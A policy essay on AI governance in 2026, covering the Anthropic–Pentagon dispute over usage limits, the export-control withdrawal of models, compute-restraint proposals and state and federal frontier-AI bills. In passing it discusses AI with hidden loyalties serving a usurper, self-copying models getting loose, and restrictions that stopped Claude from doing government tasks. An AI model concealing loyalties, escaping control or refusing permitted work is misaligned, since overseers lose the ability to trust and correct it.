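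The Act's high-risk rules are therefore becoming a late constraint for some uses, more because of poor preparation than a decision to abandon them. Employers and banks will have had six and a half years, from the Act's proposal to December 2027, to build AI into their routines. The fixed dates give companies certainty and prevent slow standards bodies from holding up the law indefinitely, but legislators can still move the dates again. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for another delay, and they will have more systems in use to defend.

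## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

The EU AI Act exempts AI that a government uses exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the United States has no general federal AI law. So when the Pentagon began using commercial AI models, some of the clearest limits on their use were in the suppliers' own terms. In February 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused to drop two of these limits, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. In June the government used a separate power to make the company withdraw two models from the market.

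### The contract and its two limits

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

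Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow certain principles, running software that can detect and block harmful requests, and making customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for government, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

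Lin found that these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests to Claude or alter a model it had delivered, so it had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

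### The break in February 2026

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might be sabotaged. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

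Anthropic refused on 26 February. It complained that the Pentagon's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026). The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

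Within a week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access to Claude, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause work that used it. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation letter, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

### The two lawsuits

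The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military purchasing law that grew out of a 2010 bill | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation it covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Main actions at issue | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
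| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a failed contract negotiation |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, after the decision |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, two to one, 25 September |

In California, the government had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against a critic. She noted that Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which made little sense if he feared sabotage.

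In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered the narrower question of whether the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for this doubt. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

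On free speech, Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract and acted against it only when negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion.

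The California record weakens the majority's two examples. The refused requests that the government cited there came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These examples are weak evidence of a danger to national security, but better evidence that the two sides might disagree about the contract during a war, which is a reasonable worry for a military customer.

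Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic. The Yale Journal on Regulation observes that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used security law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules. Anthropic would have lost one customer in an ordinary cancellation, but Hegseth's announcement threatened its business with every company that sells to the military. In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban that still let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

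Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

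### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The clause OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety rules. OpenAI also listed three "red lines", reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which bar the Pentagon from using the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

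Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that the limit on weapons applies only where law or policy already requires human control, which makes it weaker than it appears. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive, and the limit would change with it.

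OpenAI considers its technical safeguards stronger than a usage policy. It runs the models on its own cloud system and does not install them on devices such as drones. It also runs classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests, and says these let it check that the Pentagon respects the red lines. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof of this, because outsiders cannot inspect a classified system.

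If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic is harder to understand. A supplier that runs the model and updates its safety software can interrupt an operation more easily than one that hands over a finished model. The Pentagon probably cared less about technical interference than about having the final say under the contract, which OpenAI's clause largely gave it.

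Less is public about other suppliers. Common Dreams, citing the *New York Times*, reported in late February that Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement and that Google was close to one. Under Hegseth's January order, both would face the demand for "any lawful use".

### The case for leaving the decision to the government

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut the budget, but neither has the same control over a company's chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Musk's control of Ukraine's satellite connection shows this worry is realistic. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander whose mission used several companies' software might also have to work out which rules applied.

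Rules set by a private company are especially awkward in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on. An early legal analysis in Lawfare also accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability.

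"All lawful uses" still excludes torture, attacks on civilians and wiretaps without the required court order. But in secret programmes, government lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, and the public may not learn of their decision for years. The government has used its reading of the word "relevant" to justify collecting phone records, which is a good reason to want a limit that does not depend on how it interprets the law.

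### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Amodei argued in the negotiations that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. In 2018 the Supreme Court required the police to get a warrant before obtaining a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But federal agencies have argued that they need no warrant to buy similar records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Agencies can also lawfully read public posts and keep records from earlier investigations, though all this information reveals little until someone combines it.

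The cost of putting personal records together used to protect most people. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs one working day to turn such records into a profile of one person's habits, friends and opinions. Profiling a million people would take about 4,000 analysts a full year. If an AI system could produce each profile for a dollar, the same job would cost $1 million. That would remove one of the main obstacles to mass surveillance without any change in the law. The German census judgment of 1983 rested on a similar concern about computers.

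Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Claude makes mistakes, and Amodei thought it could not yet choose targets dependably enough when an error would kill people. A manufacturer often knows a product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and it is normal for an aircraft maker to set a maximum load. The argument is persuasive for current models, but it would weaken if better models proved reliable. It also gives Anthropic no special authority to decide how reliable a weapon must be, because militaries already accept some risk of error from human soldiers.

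Anthropic also denied that it wanted a veto. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) stressed the company's work for the military, including being the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If a company declines a job and helps its replacement take over, it controls only its own work. This defence is weaker once the military has built Claude into its systems, because a refusal then disrupts work already under way.

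### The case for leaving the decision to Congress

A statute would be a better permanent basis for these limits than a supplier's contract or the Pentagon's own policy. A contract is private, covers one supplier and lasts only as long as both parties want it. A Pentagon policy covers every supplier, but the officials it restrains can change it. A statute would apply to all suppliers and to later administrations, and legislators would have to defend it in public.

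Congress has set such limits before. It limited wiretaps in 1978, and in 2003 it cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to search many databases for signs of terrorism. It let some of the programme's tools continue for foreign intelligence. A similar law today could require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to combine purchased records about Americans, whichever company supplied the model.

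Leaving the limits to Congress is the best of the three answers in principle, but it has practical weaknesses. Congress has been unable even to settle the future of Section 702, so it might take years to pass a law, and until then the Pentagon would in practice decide how it uses AI. Even after a law passes, secret rulings or a clause in another law can strip it of its effect without the public noticing.

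### How much a company's terms can protect

A contractual limit protects the public only if the customer cannot get the same service elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that the Pentagon had an agreement in principle with OpenAI a few hours after the designation. In an invented example, four companies can supply a good enough model, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping a limit under pressure. The chance that all four keep it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the Pentagon needs only one to drop the limit. In reality, companies that have watched the government punish Anthropic are probably less likely to refuse.

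Enforcing limits that exist only on paper, like those in the Claude Gov contract, depends on the Pentagon reporting its own breaches. Building limits into the model avoids that dependence, but the D.C. Circuit treated such built-in restrictions as part of the reason the Pentagon could exclude Claude. If that ruling stands, a supplier that makes its limits effective takes a greater legal risk.

The company can also change its mind. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and the Americans protected by the remaining two had no right to stop it from giving those up too. Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public. Court filings showed what the Pentagon had demanded, and people could compare OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic had wanted. Congress therefore knows much more about what it might need to regulate.

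The Pentagon's dependence on its suppliers protected Anthropic less than it had protected AT&T in the 1950s, because this time the Pentagon had several suppliers to choose from. Still, the Pentagon needed six months to remove Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was also trying to adopt Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, to defend against cyberattacks.

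Dependence may even have hurt Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the judges considered this less serious than the danger of a court supervising how the military gets "vital AI technology" during a war.

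### The June withdrawal and access before release

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign countries and people. An online AI model has users all over the world, so a rule against supplying foreigners can make it hard to offer the model to anyone.

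A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, connects the withdrawal with an executive order issued the same month. The order called for a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that knows the government can take a model off the market has a strong reason to volunteer it for testing.

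Such a system has advantages. A model that can find flaws in widely used software might do great damage in its first days, and officials may know of threats that they cannot share with the developer. Testing before release constrains the model before any business depends on it. The government can also correct a mistake quickly, as the return of Anthropic's models after less than three weeks suggests. A formal licensing law might take years to pass and be much harder to adjust.

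But this arrangement gives the government much of the power of a licensing agency without the usual duties. A licensing law would normally state what an applicant must show, how soon officials must answer and where to appeal. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration would not disclose how its system works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

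Courts are also a weaker check here than they were on the supply-chain designation. The main export control law, passed in 2018, exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used successfully in California. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but the order may end before the court rules. Lin's final ruling came more than five months after Anthropic sued, while the June withdrawal lasted 19 days. A developer may also hesitate to sue officials who will soon examine its next model.

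The government is both a customer that wants fewer limits on use and a regulator that can take a product off the market. Even if officials keep these roles apart, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms has to consider what might happen to its next release. Congress could reduce this danger without slowing urgent action by adapting the EU's rule for emergency face recognition, which lets police act first and seek approval within a day. It could let the Commerce Department withdraw a model immediately, but make the order lapse within days unless the department gives written reasons and a court approves them.

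## Proposals to limit frontier AI while limits are still possible

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over terms for models that the military was already using. Some researchers want governments to prepare limits earlier, while they can still keep anyone from training a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper recommends preparations that would let governments halt AI development later, but it doesn't propose a halt now.

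### Barnett's plan for restraint

Under the plan, governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, where hardware checks would show whether anyone was using the chips for forbidden training. They would also track chip production, so that new chips went only to these sites, and restrict research that lets developers train powerful models with less compute. States would inspect one another, because none would hold back for long if it suspected a rival of going ahead. People could keep using existing models.

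Barnett concentrates on training because training is much easier to detect than use is. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training and have no way to prove to a foreign inspector that they have deleted them all. The Dutch government had a similar problem after the Second World War with copies of the lists of Jews.

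The plan is meant to prevent any "catastrophically dangerous" model, which Barnett defines as one that could cause mass harm, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. This definition is so broad that some existing systems may come close to meeting it, since leading AI companies already use their models in their own research. Barnett assumes that existing systems fall short of it. If that assumption is wrong, governments would already have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, which Barnett thinks may be too difficult to do.

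### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip owners evade monitoring | Existing chips spread too widely to trace; new chips come from too many places to track | |
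| Compute thresholds | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Training keeps getting more efficient; new kinds of AI need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a dangerous system that can copy itself gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; rivalries deepen or more countries develop leading AI | |

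The five developments in the last column all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy easily and can't take back. Chips are easier to control because only a few factories can make the best ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Barnett therefore wants governments to start with hardware by tracing existing chips, restricting exports of chipmaking equipment and requiring new chips to report their location.

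Barnett rates a refusal to allow inspections as reversible because governments can change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep mistrust. But Barnett also acknowledges that enforcement might, in extreme cases, require military force against another country's AI programme. The full plan could therefore carry a risk of war, even if the early preparations are cheap, as the paper argues.

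Because nobody knows where the points of no return are, Barnett concludes that governments should act early. This uncertainty is a good reason to protect an option that is easy to keep and impossible to recover once lost. It is a weaker reason for burdensome measures, since it would justify them at almost any date. In the timing example at the start, Barnett's argument supports the claim that late control is becoming less likely to work, but Barnett does not estimate the probability of the harm.

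### How quickly a compute threshold wears out

Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the time for it to fall by a factor of F is

time in years = ln(F) / ln(g).

By this formula, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years (2.303/1.099) at the slower rate and about seven months (2.303/4.094) at the faster rate. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

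| Chips needed | Fall in compute | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10-fold | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 20 months |
| 1 | 100,000-fold | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The last row is extreme, since a single chip may not have enough memory to train a large model. But the columns differ enough to change the policy. A threshold could be useful for years at the slower rate, but might fail within one presidential term at the faster rate.

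Small clusters may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain in efficiency appears only when developers train at large scale. If so, someone with 100 chips would catch up more slowly than the table implies, though a large company would still benefit fully.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, as the EU AI Act allows for its own threshold, but this would cover more ordinary research and require them to monitor smaller clusters. They could also restrict the research itself, which Barnett thinks they would have to do to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, since inspectors might track AI researchers and regularly interview them about their work. It may be feasible while relatively few people can advance the most capable models,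 but it would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Company influence and dependence on AI

Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Each rating is plausible on its own, since voters can elect a government that ignores lobbyists, while a hospital that has rebuilt its work around AI can't quickly go back. But Barnett's chart of how the 15 developments affect one another shows that each makes the other worse. Companies campaign for wider use of AI, and wider use gives them more influence. Their influence may therefore be reversible only before society comes to depend on AI. Reversing it could also be slow, as it was with AT&T, whose power the government took seventy years to reverse.

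Dependence might also be less of an obstacle than Barnett suggests. The plan would leave existing models running, so a hospital would keep the system it already uses and lose only future improvements. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models would lose much more, and they would probably lead the opposition.

The public may also turn against AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two well-known scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI, saying that in both, each change reinforces the trend and hardly anyone organises against it. Past technologies met organised resistance, which sometimes changed their course. Barnett also allows that job losses or misuse could weaken public support for AI. But a backlash is hard to rely on because it may come too late or lead to poor rules.

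### Guarding against people who would seize power

Barnett worries mainly about AI that governments can't contain. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the danger of AI that faithfully obeys someone who wants to take power illegally. People who attempt this, or who try to stay in office after losing an election, have always needed many others to cooperate, and coups have sometimes failed because soldiers and civil servants refused. If AI systems could do much of their work, a leader would need fewer people to agree. The danger could come from a head of government, a military commander or the executives of an AI company.

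One set of proposals would establish rules on legitimate use before anyone has a reason to break them. AI companies would train models to refuse to help anyone take power unlawfully, and governments would require their AI systems to follow the law rather than any one official. To share control, companies would prevent any individual from secretly changing a model's instructions or keeping the most capable systems to themselves, and outside auditors would check models for hidden loyalties. Companies would also disclose what their models can do and how they use them internally, so that others would notice if a small group had a much more powerful system than anyone else.

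The argument depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Guarding a building or arresting a minister is physical work, and AI is more advanced at office tasks. But a modern government does a great deal through them, such as paying soldiers, sorting intelligence and issuing orders. Even without robots, a leader who no longer needed officials for these tasks would face fewer refusals.

"Legitimate" is also hardest to define when a rule about it is most needed, such as after a disputed election, when both sides may claim to be the lawful government. A model that obeyed whoever held office would help a usurper who had taken power, but refusing everybody could paralyse a lawful government. Shared control can prevent either side from acting alone without anyone first having to decide who is right. However, it also slows decisions, which could be serious in an attack.

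Governments have to adopt these safeguards early because a leader who already controls such a system is in a good position to block them. The dispute over Claude also suggests that a government may resist them. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", and a court accepted restrictions trained into the model as evidence that the supplier might be unreliable. A company that trained its models to refuse unlawful orders could therefore lose the government as a customer, although the government's power most needs checking.

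### Public AI and divided control

Another way to limit this power is to give more people the means to build AI. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar recommends public access to computing, rules that make competing services work together, and support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, warned at a December 2025 event that three companies already controlled two-thirds of AI computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

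In 2025 two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a public AI model, Apertus. It is an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model of this size can be good enough for translation or for answering routine questions at a public office. The office can use it for those jobs without accepting a company's terms, but it can't replace a frontier model for the hardest work. Governments would have to spend far more to match the frontier. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026.

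Public ownership also gives the government control of the system. Davidson and colleagues would not trust the government with sole control either, so their safeguards would have to cover a public data centre as well.

Open-weight models would keep AI from having a single owner, but they conflict directly with Barnett's plan. Kshirsagar sees them as the main way to spread the benefits of AI, while Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model's weights almost impossible to reverse. Both could accept open models that are clearly less capable than the level at which models become dangerous. They would still disagree about where that level is, and the models that would most challenge the leading companies are also likely to be the most dangerous.

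In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing power among institutions, as a constitution does. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, without claiming that these systems are persons. They want each of the four actors to check the others. They argue that such systems already help decide who gets a job or a loan, and that existing law tends to treat them as ordinary products.

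This approach helps us ask who can overrule an AI system. But unlike a court, which has its own judges and legal authority, an AI system has an owner who can usually change or replace it. Calling the system an actor may draw attention away from that owner. If one company supplies the AI used by a ministry, its auditor and the court that hears complaints about it, the three bodies may look separate but share the same errors or hidden loyalties.

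### What happened after the railway busts

Wheeler (2026) argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that regulators should prepare for a financial crash, because their opportunity to keep the AI market open may end suddenly. Unless they act first, a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. In a crash, lenders stop financing weaker companies, and firms with profits from other businesses can buy them cheaply.

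American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at the peak in the early 1870s construction accounted for nearly 5% of the country's GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Kshirsagar reports that ownership became much more concentrated after a financial panic in 1873, and that seven financial groups held two-thirds of the track early in the twentieth century. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but its limits did not properly take effect until almost twenty years later. So the railways consolidated even though regulators had plenty of time to act after the first crash.

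Zuckerman's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railways from 1870 to 1890. Zuckerman fears that the AI boom will have similar political consequences to the railway boom. The railway owners' wealth helped them bribe politicians, and the main democratic reforms came decades later.

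Even so, railways spread their benefits widely. They charged farmers by weight and distance, couldn't see which farms were most profitable, and mostly stayed out of farming. Kshirsagar argues that none of these restraints applies to the large AI companies. No regulator caps their prices, they can see from their records which customers' products are succeeding, and they can launch competing products. Railway tracks also lasted for decades and remained useful after their owners went bankrupt. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, so a newcomer could not build much of a business on a failed rival's old chips.

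That estimate may be too low, since large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, and the buildings and power connections last longer. Kshirsagar probably also overstates how much model developers depend on a single cloud company, because OpenAI, for instance, buys computing from several. But the main difference from the railways remains. Fortune notes that until recently much of the money for the AI boom came from the profits of the largest technology companies, which would probably survive a crash that ruined their smaller rivals.

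Regulators would have to decide before a crash how to treat emergency mergers. American competition law can allow a company to buy a failing rival if no less harmful buyer is available, and in a crash there may be few other buyers. In June 2026 testimony published by the Senate banking committee, West (2026) urged Congress to strengthen oversight of AI companies' finances before a crisis and to prevent a bailout. A government that rescues a company without conditions loses a good opportunity to limit the company's power. A crash could also damage Barnett's plan, because bankrupt owners would sell their chips to the highest bidders, and inspectors would have more places to search.

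### State laws and federal bills

American legislators have so far passed much milder measures. Three states require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information, while three proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the federal proposals.

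| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Mostly reveals it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Mostly reveals it |
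| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Reveals it, with an outside check |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Could limit it case by case |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Limits release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to others, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could limit development as well as release |

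The state laws limit companies only slightly. Under the California law, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, but it writes that framework itself. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of that. The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left this out.

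Disclosure can still be valuable. Barnett wants governments to require reports on capabilities and incidents because otherwise a company could train a dangerous model without any official knowing. California also requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and Davidson and colleagues expect some of the danger to come from that use. Audits help more because a company that describes only its own tests can leave out the worrying ones. None of the three laws lets a state stop a training run or restricts how much computing power one company may own.

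All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act sets the clearest limit, because a company would need the government's explicit approval to release a model. But the company would already have trained the model by the time it applied. A refusal would keep the model from the public, but someone could still steal it, and the company's leaders could still misuse it.

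The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Barnett's plan because it could slow development itself. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 5-fold at the slower of Barnett's two rates and about 465-fold at the faster one. A fixed compute threshold in such a law could be badly out of date before anyone enforced it, so the regulator would need the power to change it. The Act's limits on capability growth would be less affected if they relied on tests of what models can do, but such tests often miss important abilities.

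None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. States could experiment, and some limits would remain if the federal regulator were weak or politically captured. But companies would have to follow several sets of rules, which is easier for large developers than for small ones.

### The case for resilience

Some researchers reject this emphasis on controlling models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than capabilities improve. A model that can diagnose patients well doesn't change medicine until hospitals alter their procedures and somebody accepts responsibility for mistakes. If the researchers are right, governments have more time than the speed of AI progress suggests, and can learn from early uses before they legislate.

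Kapoor and colleagues want to spend that time reforming institutions and making society more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that defences often work best outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a legitimate business from a scammer. The recipient's email filter has more information, and it works whichever model wrote the message. Similarly, a utility that uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software is safer against every attacker, including one with a stolen model.

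Limits on who may have a model fail badly once a copy escapes, because a society that relied on them has built few other defences. Barnett's own table partly supports this objection, since it lists the escape of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

Early rules may also fit later technology badly. Wheeler (2026), in the Brookings essay *Governing the AI Transition*, supports regulation but warns that legislators "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". Wheeler's example is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed to encourage competition, but "scale won" anyway. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, makes a stronger claim. It argues that in the antitrust decrees against AT&T and IBM, regulators concentrated on the successful companies of the day and failed to see where technology was going. California's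 governor gave a similar reason in 2024 for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. He thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give people false confidence while smaller ones became just as dangerous.

The most serious objection is that strict control would itself concentrate power. To keep chips traceable, Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing from large data centres instead. That would strengthen the few cloud companies that already control most AI computing. Licences and inspections also cost a start-up proportionally more than an established company. If the government runs the system, it gains a list of everyone with substantial computing power and the authority to decide what they may do with it. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that such concentration also makes society less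 safe, because a single mistake or abuse at the centre then affects everybody.

### Replies to the resilience case

Slow adoption protects people mainly from harms that require wide adoption. A hospital's reluctance to adopt AI doesn't stop a small group from using it to plan a coup or design a weapon. Slow adoption might even make these dangers worse, because defenders may adopt new tools more slowly than attackers do. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which danger is more likely. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable if the main worry is lost jobs and biased decisions, but less so if it is a single dangerous model.

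Resilience also takes time to build. Utilities may need years to replace vulnerable equipment, and a limit on training could give them that time. Kapoor and colleagues favour a range of defences, so they could accept a temporary limit in principle. They would want evidence that the value of the extra time outweighed the lost benefits, and Barnett does not try to measure either.

The record on ill-fitting rules is less one-sided than critics suggest. Even AEI concedes that nobody can know whether the decrees slowed AI, and the 1956 decree led to more invention outside telecommunications by making Bell's patents free. The 1996 Act failed to stop concentration, but that doesn't show that having no law would have worked better. A bad rule does less damage if legislators can correct it easily. Reporting rules are fairly easy to correct, because a company loses nothing when it stops filing a useless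 report. A ban on research is harder to correct, because scientists may leave the field and nobody sees the discoveries they would have made.

The two sides largely agree on some measures. *AI as Normal Technology* also supports incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because they help governments learn what AI is doing. Legislators could adopt these measures without deciding whether a dangerous model is close.

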